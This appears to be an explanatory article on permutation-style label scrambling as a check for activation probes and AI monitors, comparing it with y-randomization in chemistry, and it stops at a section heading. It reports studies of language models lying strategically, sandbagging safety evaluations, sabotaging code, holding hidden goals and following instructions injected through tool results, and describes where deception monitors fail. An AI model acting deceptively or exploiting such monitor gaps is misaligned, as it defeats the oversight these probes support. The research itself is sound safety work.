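# Label and input scrambling as validity checks for probes and monitors of model internals

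## What does a probe measure, and what does scrambling its data test?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state and returns a score for some property, such as whether the model is deceiving its user. Label scrambling is a statistical check in which an analyst randomly reassigns the labels ("deceptive", "honest") among the examples, repeats the whole analysis, and sees whether the probe performs as well as before. If it does, the original result was no evidence that the labels were related to the model's internal state. Chemists have used the same check for decades on models that predict a compound's activity from its structure.

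### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations, with thousands of entries in a large model. Most probes take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. A token's activations depend on everything before it, so they can contain information about an instruction given at the start of the conversation.

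The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and averages over the tokens. In the notation of Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, with **x**ⱼ for the activations at token j, n for the number of tokens, **w** for the weights and b for a constant, the score is

score = (1/n) Σⱼ **w**·**x**ⱼ + b

Fitting the probe means choosing **w** and b so that examples labelled "deceptive" score high and the others score low. The usual method is logistic regression, which converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 and penalises confident mistakes most. Fitting does not change the language model. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), tens to hundreds of labelled examples can be enough, and running the probe adds almost no computation because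 the model computes the activations anyway.

When each training example has more numbers than there are training examples, a linear classifier can perfectly fit almost any labelling of them, even a random one. A perfect score on the training data is therefore weak evidence of a real pattern, so analysts score the probe on examples held out from training.

The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name hides a simple quantity. Take one deceptive and one honest example at random, with probe scores S⁺ and S⁻. Then, as Gao (2026) writes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*,

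AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Ten deceptive and ten honest responses make 100 deceptive-honest pairs. If the deceptive response scores higher in 94 of them and ties in 2, the AUROC is 0.95, whereas random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a probe used as a monitor needs a score above which the system flags the text, stops the model or calls a human. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes inside a live model, gives a small example. It fitted probes to the activations of GPT-2, an old and small model, on 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic. It used 70% of the comments for fitting, 15% for deciding when to stop training and 15% for the final test. Held-out AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.85, depending on the layer. With a threshold of 0.5 on one of these probes, a friendly remark about a recipe scored 0.025 and the model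 went on to answer, while an insult scored 0.991 and the software cut the reply off after one token.

### A probe for deception

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tried two training sets. One consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. The other, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes, presents the same factual sentence as the model's own response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe is trained to distinguish the two cases from the activations. The last five tokens of the sentence are left out, so that it stops at, for example, "The blue whale is the..." and the probe can't simply learn whether the finished statement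 is true.

The tests were much more elaborate than the training data. In one, the model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct plays a trading agent that has received an insider tip and may lie about it when its boss asks. In another, it deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception (a 1% false positive rate), the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The paper still called current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

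Their caution looks right, because a later replication lowered the detection figure. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and could match the published result only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold from single-token scores pooled over all the chats, whereas the method as described first averages the scores within each response. With the threshold set as described, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

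### What a shuffle destroys

Suppose an analyst has 200 responses, 60 of them deceptive, and records only whether each response's activations read high or low along some direction. The counts below are invented. The figures in brackets are the average counts after shuffling the labels.

| | High reading | Low reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 50 (21) | 10 (39) | 60 |
| Honest | 20 (49) | 120 (91) | 140 |
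| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

The totals along the edges are the marginal distributions, which show how often each label and each reading occurs, regardless of the other. The four inner cells are the joint distribution, which shows how often each label occurs with each reading. In this table, 83% of the deceptive responses have a high reading, compared with 14% of the honest ones.

Shuffling the labels pairs them with readings at random but keeps the totals at 60 deceptive labels and 70 high readings. On average, each inner cell becomes its row total times its column total divided by 200, so both groups have a high reading 35% of the time. In any one shuffle, the top-left cell lands between 15 and 27 about 19 times in 20, and it essentially never comes near 50. An analyst can also shuffle labels only within groups, such as topics, which preserves more of the original structure.

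### The test, step by step

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, too many for a four-cell table, so the test uses the probe's score to measure the pairing. Suppose the held-out AUROC with the true labels is 0.97.

1. Shuffle the labels among the examples and leave the activations alone.
2. Fit a new probe to the scrambled labels. Redo every choice that depended on the labels, such as which layer to use or when to stop training.
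3. Score the new probe on held-out examples, which also carry scrambled labels.
4. Repeat with fresh shuffles, 99 times for instance. The resulting scores are the null distribution: the spread of AUROCs to expect when labels and activations have no relation.
5. Count how many of the scrambled runs scored 0.97 or better.

The refitting in step 2 is easy to skip, but skipping it changes what is tested. Shuffling only the held-out labels and rescoring the old probe tests whether that particular probe beats chance. If the probe is refitted after each shuffle, the test is whether the procedure can learn anything from these data that beats chance. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) draws this distinction and concludes that the second test requires repeating the whole procedure after each shuffle.

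The count turns into a p-value. With m scrambled runs, of which b score at least as well as the real one,

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

If none of 99 scrambled runs does as well, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four do, p = 0.05.

Many published analyses have left out the added 1s, which are needed because the true labelling is itself one of the possible labellings. If labels and activations are unrelated, the true labelling's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 scrambled ones, so it comes first one time in a hundred. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the true labelling among the shuffles, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes. Without the 1s, p would be 0 whenever every shuffle scored below the true labelling, as if chance could never have produced the result. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010)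 objects to this and works out how much the omission raises the false alarm rate. If labels and activations are unrelated, an analyst who runs 20 shuffles, uses b/m and rejects at 0.05 will raise a false alarm 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. With the 1s, the rate is 1 in 21, just under the intended 5%.

The same formula applies to probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent emotional responses in a dead fish, recommends this kind of test for claims about the internals of neural networks. Twenty runs are enough to allow a p-value below 0.05, and the test takes little compute because each run can reuse the stored activations.

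A p-value doesn't measure how good the probe is. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. If the held-out set has 500 independent examples of each class, scrambled AUROCs will mostly fall between 0.46 and 0.54, so a mediocre probe with an AUROC of 0.60 will almost certainly get the same p-value of 0.01 as one with an AUROC of 0.97. The real score is therefore worth publishing alongside the whole null distribution.

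### Which claim the test bears on

The null hypothesis, the statement that a small p-value counts against, is narrow. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) gives it as independence of the data and the labels. For a probe, it is that labels and activations are unrelated:

Pr(activations, label) = Pr(activations) × Pr(label)

The p-value also relies on exchangeability, meaning that all permitted shuffles are equally likely under the null hypothesis. Replies from the same conversation can break this condition because they tend to share a label and a topic.

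Rejecting this hypothesis supports the claim that **the label can be decoded** from the activations. People who build probes usually want to make a stronger claim, such as that **the probe reads the named property**, for example deception, or that **the monitor works in deployment**. Scrambling directly tests only whether the label can be decoded. Gao describes a similar progression of claims for monitors of AI agents, but the middle claim there requires the activations to improve on a competent classifier that sees only the observable text.

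In the contrasting-instructions data, the two classes differ by an instruction in the prompt. Since activations depend on the prompt, something in them had to correlate with the label unless the instruction had no effect on Llama's activations. A probe trained on those data would very probably have passed a scrambling test, but the test would not have identified what correlated with the label.

Whether the probe measured deception depends partly on the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the insider-trading scenario instructs the model to play a trading bot called Alpha. A model that lies to Alpha's boss may be trying to plant a false belief, or it may be acting out a part for a user it doesn't intend to fool. Both cases are labeled "deceptive", and shuffling can't separate them. There is also some direct evidence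 that the contrasting-instructions recipe picks up something narrower than deception in general. Natarajan and colleagues applied it to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on a set of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew. The AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than chance and means that, more often than not, the honest response got the higher deception score. A different model may behave differently, so this doesn't overturn the Llama results, but it suggests that the name "deception probe" overstates what the probe detects.

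Claims about how a probe will perform in deployment can be wrong even when it ranks cases very well. Gao monitored an agent under attack from malicious instructions planted in the results of its tools. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set in advance for a 5% false positive rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed those instructions. (Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases and treats the result as insufficiently supported.) This can happen because AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless cases, while a strict threshold depends on the few harmless cases that score highest. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a less extreme example, in which a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of the offending runs at a 2% false positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%. Scrambled labels would almost never produce an AUROC as high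 as either of these, so both probes would presumably pass a label-scrambling test.

Deployment also brings inputs unlike the training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and had to redesign them before Google used probes in Gemini. Cooney and colleagues tested the Goldowsky-Dill probe using balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers. The median was 0.85 for models prompted to lie but 0.52 for models trained to lie, where 0.5 is chance.

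Better data and bigger probes seem to improve detection. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and detected sabotage by coding agents with an AUROC of 0.987, slightly higher than the best text-reading monitor in its comparison. It also reports good results on models with trained-in hidden goals, the kind of case where earlier probes had performed near chance.

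## What did chemists learn from scrambling the labels of their models?

A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) is a formula that predicts a compound's activity from numbers describing its structure, called molecular descriptors. The descriptors correspond to a probe's activations, and the measured activity, such as the concentration that halves a microbe's growth, corresponds to the probe's label. Early QSARs used a few descriptors with a clear physical meaning, such as log P, which measures how much more readily a compound dissolves in a fatty solvent than in water. Software can now compute thousands of descriptors, but measuring a compound's activity still takes a laboratory experiment. Chemists have therefore often had twenty or thirty compounds and many more descriptors to choose from.

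The classical formula is a linear regression on the few descriptors that the chemist ends up choosing:

activity = b₀ + b₁d₁ + … + b_k d_k

Chemists usually judge the formula by r², the share of the variation in activity that the formula accounts for. They compute r² on the same compounds they used to fit the formula, so overfitting raises it. To compute a second measure, Q², they leave out each compound in turn and predict its activity from a formula fitted to the rest.

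### Good fits to random numbers

If a chemist tests 53 descriptors that have nothing to do with the activity, each still has a 5% chance of passing the usual significance test. If the descriptors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵³, or 93%. The published formula may then contain a single descriptor, and readers will judge it as if the chemist had never tried the other 52.

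Topliss and Costello (1972), in *Chance correlations in structure-activity studies using multiple regression analysis*, warned chemists early on about chance correlations. Topliss and Edwards (1979), in *Chance factors in studies of quantitative structure-activity relationships*, ran simulated QSAR studies on random numbers, varying the number of observations and the number of available descriptors. They used a stepwise regression program, which adds or drops descriptors according to how much each improves the fit. High r² values were common under some conditions, although there was less chance correlation overall than an earlier study had reported.

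Topliss and Edwards insisted on distinguishing the number of descriptors a chemist screens from the number in the final equation. The risk of a chance correlation depends heavily on the first number, but a reader of the equation sees only the second. When Topliss and Edwards re-examined some published QSARs with this in mind, they found the correlations less significant than the original papers had claimed.

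*Basic Validation Procedures for Regression Models in QSAR and QSPR Studies* (Kiralj and Ferreira, 2009) describes a rule of thumb, named after Topliss, that calls for at least five compounds per descriptor. If a chemist chooses k descriptors in advance and fits them to the shuffled activities of n compounds, the average r² over all shuffles is k/(n − 1). With five compounds per descriptor, that average is a little over 0.2. But chemists generally count only the descriptors in the equation, so the rule doesn't protect against chance correlations found by searching through many candidate descriptors.

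### Why each scrambled run needs its own search

Label scrambling, which chemists call y-randomization or y-scrambling because y stands for the activity, can account for the search only if the analyst repeats the search after every shuffle. Kubinyi (2004), in *Validation and Predictivity of QSAR Models*, measured how much this matters using the Selwood dataset, a standard test case with 31 compounds related to the antibiotic antimycin and 53 candidate descriptors. A computer can try all 317,682 formulas that use up to four of these descriptors.

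Kubinyi ranked the formulas by F, the ratio of explained to unexplained variation, adjusted for the number of descriptors and compounds. The best formula used three descriptors and had an F of 23.27. He then ran 1,000 scrambled analyses of each kind.

| Random part | Descriptors in each run | 95% of runs had F below | 99% of runs had F below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled activities | The three from the real formula | 6.6 | 9.9 |
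| Shuffled activities | Best set from a new search | 12.3 | 16.0 |

The first row shows the shortcut, which Kubinyi calls inappropriate. The three descriptors were selected because they gave the best fit to the true activities among 317,682 formulas, but the scrambled runs in that row involved no such selection. A formula with an F of 11 would beat more than 99% of the runs in the first row but miss the 5% level in the second.

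The real formula is well above both limits. Kubinyi found that with 30 random-number descriptors to choose from, 95% of the best formulas had an F below 13.0, and with 80 the limit was 18.1. Extrapolating from this, he estimated that it would take 120 to 150 random descriptors for more than 5% of searches to beat the real formula. Modern descriptor software can easily generate more than that.

His next experiment is a good reason not to rely too heavily on a formula's passing the scrambling test. He split the 31 compounds at random into 21 for building a formula and 10 for testing it, searched all 317,682 formulas for the best one, and repeated this 1,000 times. About three-quarters of the chosen formulas had a Q² above 0.6, which most QSAR modellers would accept. On the ten held-out compounds, however, only 6% reached an r² of 0.5, and only about 44% did better than predicting the average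 activity.

These results are compatible. The scrambling test gives good evidence that something among the 53 descriptors relates to activity in the Selwood data, but not that the search picked the right descriptors. With 21 compounds, it seems mostly to have picked poor ones. Q² didn't reveal this because the search used all the compounds to choose the descriptors before each was left out in turn.

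### Shuffled activities and random descriptors give different nulls

An analyst can also break the relation between descriptors and activities by keeping the measured activities and replacing the descriptors with random numbers. Rücker, Rücker and Meringer (2007), in *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR*, showed that this method and scrambling the activities give different null distributions.

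They compared three kinds of activity data (measured, shuffled and random numbers) and two kinds of descriptor (real and random numbers). They ran the same selection method many times for each combination of the number of compounds, the number of available descriptors and the number used in the final formula, then averaged the highest r² from each run. The averages fell into two levels.

| Activities | Real descriptors | Random-number descriptors |
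|---|---|---|
| Measured | The model under test | Higher chance r² |
| Shuffled | Lower chance r² | Higher chance r² |
| Random numbers | Lower chance r² | Higher chance r² |

Whether the activities were shuffled or replaced with random numbers made little difference. Random-number descriptors fit them better by chance than real descriptors did, and Rücker and colleagues attributed the gap to correlations among the real ones. Molecular weight, number of atoms and surface area all rise together, so if one of them fails to match a shuffled set of activities, the others probably fail too. Random-number descriptors are nearly independent, so each one adds another chance of a match.

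In a simplified case, a search picks whichever of 50 random descriptors best fits the activities of 20 compounds. If the descriptors are independent, the best one typically has an r² of about 0.29. If they form ten groups of near-duplicates, the search has only about ten independent chances, and the best one typically has an r² of about 0.17. Kubinyi's figures show the same gap, with a 95% limit on F of 15.8 for 50 random descriptors and 12.3 for the 53 real descriptors with shuffled activities.

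Rücker and colleagues recommend comparing the real r² with both levels whenever possible. This double test has three possible outcomes. A real r² below both levels is no better than luck. One well above both is hard to put down to chance. The awkward case is a real r² that falls between them. Such a model beats what the search can usually extract from these particular descriptors when the activities are meaningless, but the same number of unrelated random columns would have described the activities just as well. I would

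 give the shuffled comparison more weight there, because it keeps the correlations among descriptors that the real search had to work with. In every case the margin matters, since the two levels are averages and many random runs lie above them.

The double test also helps outsiders check published models. Repeating someone else's y-randomization requires the value of every candidate descriptor for every compound, but papers often publish only the selected descriptors. The random-number version requires only the numbers of compounds, candidate descriptors and descriptors in the formula. Rücker and colleagues applied the test to several recently published equations, and some failed.

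### What happens with fifteen compounds

Kiralj and Ferreira ran y-randomization on four published datasets, with 75, 56, 50 and 15 compounds or samples for building the model. The three larger datasets passed easily. They judged that the smallest, a set of anti-inflammatory compounds, failed, even though its fit looked better than that of the other regression below.

| | 75 compounds, 5 descriptors | 15 compounds, 3 descriptors |
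|---|---|---|
| Real r² | 0.830 | 0.886 |
| Real Q² | 0.773 | 0.798 |
| Average r² to expect after shuffling, k/(n − 1) | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Highest r² in 25 scrambled runs | 0.182 | 0.563 |
| Highest Q² in 25 scrambled runs | −0.017 | 0.206 |

The table shows how much better scrambled models can score by chance with 15 compounds. The verdict of failure is harder to defend, because none of the 25 scrambled models did as well as the real one, which gives a permutation p-value of 1/26, or 0.038. Kiralj and Ferreira used a far stricter criterion, which counted a scrambled model as indistinguishable from the real one if it came within about four standard deviations of it. By that standard, 48% of the scrambled runs were too close on Q² and 24% on r².

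They also expected that slightly more runs would produce scrambled models very close to the real one. That looks doubtful, because with three fixed descriptors and roughly normal activities, a shuffle should reach an r² of 0.886 less than once in 10,000 tries. A better reason for suspicion is that their procedure keeps the already selected descriptors fixed, so it doesn't account for any search used to select them.

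They also cut the 50-compound dataset, whose model had passed, down to 15 compounds. The smaller model still had an r² of 0.897 and a Q² of 0.779, but it failed y-randomization even more clearly than the anti-inflammatory one. The chemistry of the compounds hadn't changed, so "based on chance" is probably the wrong description. Fifteen compounds were too few to rule out chance by their criterion. Their general advice, that sets of about 15 compounds are unsuitable for QSAR, is less affected by this objection than their verdicts on the two models.

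The study also shows a problem with fixed cut-offs. Under one scheme it describes, a model counts as free of chance correlation if the scrambled r² and Q² values stay below 0.2. A model with 15 compounds and three descriptors fails this test because its average scrambled r² is above 0.2. Another popular check is to plot each scrambled model's score against the correlation between the shuffled and original activities, then read off the score at zero correlation. The 15-compound model passed this check. Comparing the real score with the whole distribution of scrambled scores avoids such contradictions.

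Kiralj and Ferreira consider 10 to 25 scrambling runs enough. Ten runs may reveal a bad model, but they can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

### Guidelines and present practice

Regulators who accept computed toxicity estimates use guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). One of its five principles for validating QSAR models, agreed in 2004, is that a model should have "appropriate measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity". The principles don't mention scrambling. The OECD's longer guidance document of 2007 suggests it as one of several techniques, so a modeller could meet that principle without scrambling.

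In practice, y-scrambling has become close to a formality, at least for larger datasets. In *Constraint aware and uncertainty informed QSAR modeling of Tetrahymena pyriformis toxicity*, Khafagy, Abu Lila and colleagues (2026) modelled the toxicity of 1,792 compounds to a single-celled pond organism. They said they included y-scrambling to comply with validation guidelines and to provide a standard baseline for credibility, although it was "expected to produce favorable results for moderately sized datasets".

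They were right to expect their models to pass. They trained on 1,434 compounds and used eight descriptors in the final model. For an ordinary regression of that size, the average r² after shuffling would be 8/1433, or about 0.006. The average for their models would be higher, because the models are more flexible than a regression and they chose the eight descriptors from about 200. But their best single model had an r² of 0.945 on held-out compounds, which is too high for luck to be a serious explanation.

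Other recent papers leave out part of the procedure when they run the test. In *Machine Learning-Driven Consensus Modeling for Activity Ranking and Chemical Landscape Analysis*, Haque, Madhukar and colleagues (2025) built models to recognise compounds that block an enzyme HIV needs. They shuffled the training labels and refitted the models 100 times, and no scrambled run matched the original AUROC. They were right to refit the models, but they had first used the true labels to pick 44 of 1,652 descriptors, and they don't describe repeating this selection after each shuffle. This is Kubinyi's shortcut again, and it makes the null distribution too low.

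The omission probably didn't matter much here. Haque and colleagues had 2,271 compounds. They also built models without the 44-descriptor selection, using a standard structural fingerprint of 1,024 yes-or-no features, and those models had AUROCs of around 0.9 or higher too. With only 30 compounds, the same omission could have determined the result.

### Shuffling only the test labels

Kore, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Development and experimental validation of a machine learning model*, also did not refit their model on shuffled labels. They trained a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, to separate active from inactive antimalarial compounds. Its accuracy on 3,024 test compounds was 0.917. When they shuffled the test labels and scored the same trained model again, accuracy fell to 0.508 and AUROC to 0.492. They concluded that the model had not arisen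 by chance.

The fall was inevitable. The model called about 44% of the test compounds active, and about 47% were active. Once a shuffle breaks the link between predictions and labels, those percentages determine the expected value of every measure that depends on a threshold.

| Measure | Expected from the percentages alone | Reported after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.504 | 0.508 |
| Sensitivity (share of actives found) | 0.440 | 0.444 |
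| Specificity (share of inactives cleared) | 0.560 | 0.563 |
| Precision (share of "active" calls that are right) | 0.466 | 0.470 |

No fixed model, good or bad, can be expected to predict randomly shuffled labels, so the right-hand column was predictable without running the shuffle or knowing how Kore and colleagues built the model. They are wrong when they write that a model with no true correlation would still predict the shuffled labels accurately.

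An example with 20 test compounds, half of them active, and 10,000 models that guess by tossing a coin shows what this misses. The best of the 10,000 will usually get at least 18 of the 20 right, so an analyst who picks that model for its test score can report an accuracy of 90%. If the analyst then shuffles the test labels and rescores the same model, its accuracy drops to about 50%, and it appears to have passed. If the analyst instead shuffles the labels and repeats the search through all 10,000 models, the new winner will again get about 90%. Only the second procedure exposes the overfitting, because it repeats the selection that caused it.

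The antimalarial study made a small selection of this kind. Kore and colleagues compared nine ways of encoding the compounds' structure and preferred one partly because it had the highest accuracy on the test set. With nine options and 3,024 test compounds, this choice can hardly have added more than a percentage point to the accuracy, so the model's good score is largely real, but the shuffle provided no evidence of that.

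Shuffling only the test labels can still show whether one finished model beats chance, provided nobody used those labels to make any choices. This takes many shuffles, because each one gives only one point of the null distribution.

### Does the test still reject anything?

The clearest rejections come from studies in the older style, which had few compounds and many descriptors. Topliss and Edwards downgraded published correlations in 1979, and Rücker and colleagues still found failures among recent equations in 2007. The three recent studies above, each with more than 1,700 compounds, all passed.

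Three papers are too few to establish a pass rate for the field, and published papers are a poor source for one. A chemist whose model fails y-randomization will probably change the model or drop it, so nearly all published models could pass whether the test is useful or pointless. The size of the dataset seems the best guide to which it is. A model with a strong held-out score on thousands of compounds was nearly certain to pass before the test was run, but one built from 20 compounds and hundreds of descriptors could still fail.

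### From descriptors to activations

Probe data look at first like an extreme version of the chemists' problem, with thousands of activations and sometimes only tens or hundreds of labelled examples. But the number of features is less dangerous than it seems if the analyst doesn't choose among them. *The probability of chance correlation using partial least squares*

A 1993 study examined a method that combines all the descriptors into a few weighted sums instead of selecting individual ones. Chance correlations were much rarer than with stepwise selection. They were most frequent when there were as many descriptors as compounds, and became rarer as descriptors far outnumbered compounds. With 21 compounds, each described by a large grid of values, a cross-validated r² above 0.25 came up by chance in less than 5% of trials.

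Most linear probes are closer to that method than to stepwise selection, because they give a weight to every activation and usually penalise large weights. The equivalent of a descriptor search is choosing which layer to read, which tokens to average over, how strong to make the penalty, and which of several training sets to keep. These choices may give dozens or hundreds of combinations, far fewer than Kubinyi's 317,682. Neighbouring layers are also similar, since each adds to the same running total, so trying 40 layers gives fewer than 40 independent chances of a lucky result. Shuffling the labels while keeping the real activations accounts for this similarity automatically, as it does for correlated descriptors.

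The scores differ in a more important way. Chemists calculate r² on the same compounds they used to build the formula, so it is above zero even for scrambled activities, and the null distribution shows how far above. A probe's AUROC normally comes from held-out examples. If no choice has used their labels, scrambled runs should average about 0.5 however many activations the probe reads. An average of 0.6 over many complete reruns would suggest that the held-out labels had influenced a choice, for example because the analyst picked the layer with the best test score. Shuffling only the finished probe's test labels would miss this problem, because the average would be about 0.5 either way.

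The null hypothesis is also less plausible for probes. Most of the descriptors a program can compute may well have nothing to do with whether a compound kills a parasite, so a chemist learns something by rejecting the null hypothesis. For a probe trained on data like the contrasting instructions, some link between labels and activations is almost guaranteed, so with a few hundred examples the probe should pass a scrambling test as easily as the toxicity model did.

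## Which scrambling scheme preserves which distributions?

A global shuffle breaks every link between labels and activations, including links through the topic, length or source of the text. If a shuffle preserves one of those links, probes trained on the scrambled data can use it too, and the real probe has to use something else to outscore them. The choice of scheme therefore determines which explanations of a high score the null distribution accounts for.

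| What the analyst scrambles | What stays the same | What breaks | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, freely | Label counts; each example's activations | Every link between labels and activations | Something in the activations goes with the label |
| All labels, replaced by random draws at the observed rate | Activations; label counts only on average | Every link between labels and activations | The same, with a less exact p-value |
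| Labels within each topic or source | Label counts in each topic; the link between topic and activations | The link between labels and activations inside a topic | The activations say more about the label than topic does |
| Labels within matched pairs | One label of each kind per pair; whatever the two members share | Which member has which label | The activations separate harmful from harmless members of a pair |
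| Labels of whole conversations or prompt families | The labels' pattern inside each conversation; the likeness of its prompts | Which conversation has which labels | The link holds across conversations |
| Each activation column separately | Label counts; each activation's own distribution | The link with the labels and the correlations between activations | Labels and activations are not all unrelated to one another |
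| Each activation column, within each class | Each activation's own link with the label | Correlations between activations inside a class | The classifier uses activations in combination |

### Moving labels or moving rows

A global shuffle can assign any label to any example, and it also works when the labels aren't yes-or-no. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes probes whose target is a list of probabilities, one for each state that a hidden process might be in. The shuffle moved each list as a unit, so every scrambled target was still a valid set of probabilities and the overall distribution of targets stayed the same.

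Shuffling whole rows of activations while keeping the labels fixed gives the same null distribution as shuffling the labels, provided the analysis ignores the order of the examples and splits them into training and test sets at random. Take three examples with activations a, b and c and labels 1, 0 and 0. Reordering the labels to 0, 0, 1 gives the pairs (a, 0), (b, 0) and (c, 1). Reordering the rows to c, a, b gives (c, 1), (a, 0) and (b, 0), the same three pairs in a different order. In general, any reordering of the rows produces the same pairs as the reverse reordering of the labels, and the set of all reorderings contains the reverse of each one.

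Shuffling a probe's labels is equivalent to shuffling its input rows, so an analyst who reports both has run the same check twice. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, make the same point about brain scans, and add that shuffling the smaller side of the data takes much less computation than shuffling the images. For a probe, the smaller side is the labels.

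Neither side has to be a label. Labelle, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *BiDRA*, wanted a baseline for how well repeated drug experiments agree. They kept the first experiment of each pair and shuffled the second ones across pairs, which preserved the make-up of both sets and broke only the match of drug and cell line. (Where each item can have many partners, degree-preserving rewiring also keeps the number of partners per item.)

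### Drawing fresh labels

An analyst can also discard the labels and draw new ones at the same rate, instead of shuffling them. If 60 of 200 responses are labeled deceptive, each response is relabeled "deceptive" with probability 0.3. The number of deceptive labels then averages 60 but will usually fall between 47 and 73.

Variation in the class counts hardly affects AUROC on a dataset of that size, since chance is 0.5 whatever the counts. Similarly, in chemistry, Rücker and colleagues found that shuffled and random activities gave much the same chance r². The variation matters more for scores that depend on prevalence. A probe that labels every response honest has an accuracy of exactly 70% under every shuffle, but under fresh draws its accuracy varies between about 63% and 77%. In a test set of ten, about one draw in 35 contains no deceptive examples, which leaves the AUROC undefined.

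Redrawing the labels also weakens the justification for the p-value, which relied on the true labelling being one of a set of equally likely labellings. Here the analyst has estimated the rate of 0.3 from the labels under test. Redrawing makes most sense when the experimenter assigned the labels by coin toss, because it then repeats that procedure. Otherwise there is little reason to prefer it to a shuffle.

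### Shuffling within topics

Suppose a dataset has 200 prompts on two topics. Topic A has 80 harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones, and topic B has the reverse. A probe scores prompts only by topic, giving every A prompt a 1 and every B prompt a 0. If an analyst draws one harmful and one harmless prompt at random, there are four possible combinations of topics.

| Harmful prompt from | Harmless prompt from | Share of all pairs | Value in the AUROC |
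|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1 |
| A | A | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | ½ (tie) |
| B | B | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | ½ (tie) |
| B | A | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.64 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.80, which looks like a decent harm detector.

Under a global shuffle, if k of the 100 A prompts receive a harmful label, the AUROC is k/100. On average k is 50, and it falls between 43 and 57 in about 19 of 20 shuffles. The null distribution is therefore centred on 0.50, far below 0.80, so the probe passes.

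A within-topic shuffle always leaves 80 harmful labels in A and 20 in B. The probe gives every prompt in a topic the same score, so it makes no difference which prompts in the topic have the harmful labels. The AUROC is exactly 0.80 after every shuffle, all 99 scrambled runs tie with the real one, and p = (1 + 99)/(1 + 99) = 1. Refitting the probe doesn't change this if the training and test sets both have the same mix of topics and labels as the whole, because a probe that can use only topic will again score A as more harmful than B.

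A probe that reads harm as well as topic can still pass. Suppose every A prompt still outscores every B prompt, but within each topic the probe ranks harmful above harmless prompts with an AUROC of w. Only the same-topic pairs change, and they make up 32% of the total:

AUROC = 0.64 + 0.32w

If w is 0.9, the overall AUROC is 0.93. The within-topic shuffle returns w to about 0.5, so most scrambled runs of this finished probe have an overall AUROC between 0.77 and 0.83, well below 0.93. An analyst could also report w itself, which has a chance level of 0.5 and is easier to interpret.

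The null hypothesis of the within-topic test is conditional independence, meaning that labels and activations are unrelated once the topic is known:

Pr(activations, label | topic) = Pr(activations | topic) × Pr(label | topic)

If that is true, shuffling within a topic is as valid as a global shuffle of data without topics. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses this argument to show that the test is valid for any categorical confound.

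Medical researchers have used restricted scrambling for a similar problem. An app that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from how people walk may be detecting age or sex instead, since both affect gait and the risk of disease. In *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, Chaibub Neto (2018) simulated such data and shuffled the diagnoses within each level of the confound. In one simulation, the data contained a real disease signal and the confound had a correlation of 0.8 with the disease. The classifier passed because its AUROC was about 0.98, while the restricted null was near 0.9. In another, the correlation was 0.6 and there was no disease signal. The classifier still had an AUROC of around 0.75, which would have looked respectable on its own but was in the middle of the restricted null (p = 0.59).

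The groups within which scrambling is done can also be the layers of a model. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that matter most for sycophancy with those that matter most for lying. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same, 12 times the overlap expected from shuffling heads freely across the model. Both lists might have drawn on the same few layers, so a stricter test shuffled heads only within their own layer. In all eight models tested, the chance of an overlap at least as large as the one observed was at most 1 in 10,000 under this stricter shuffle.

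### A high restricted null doesn't prove that the probe reads the confound

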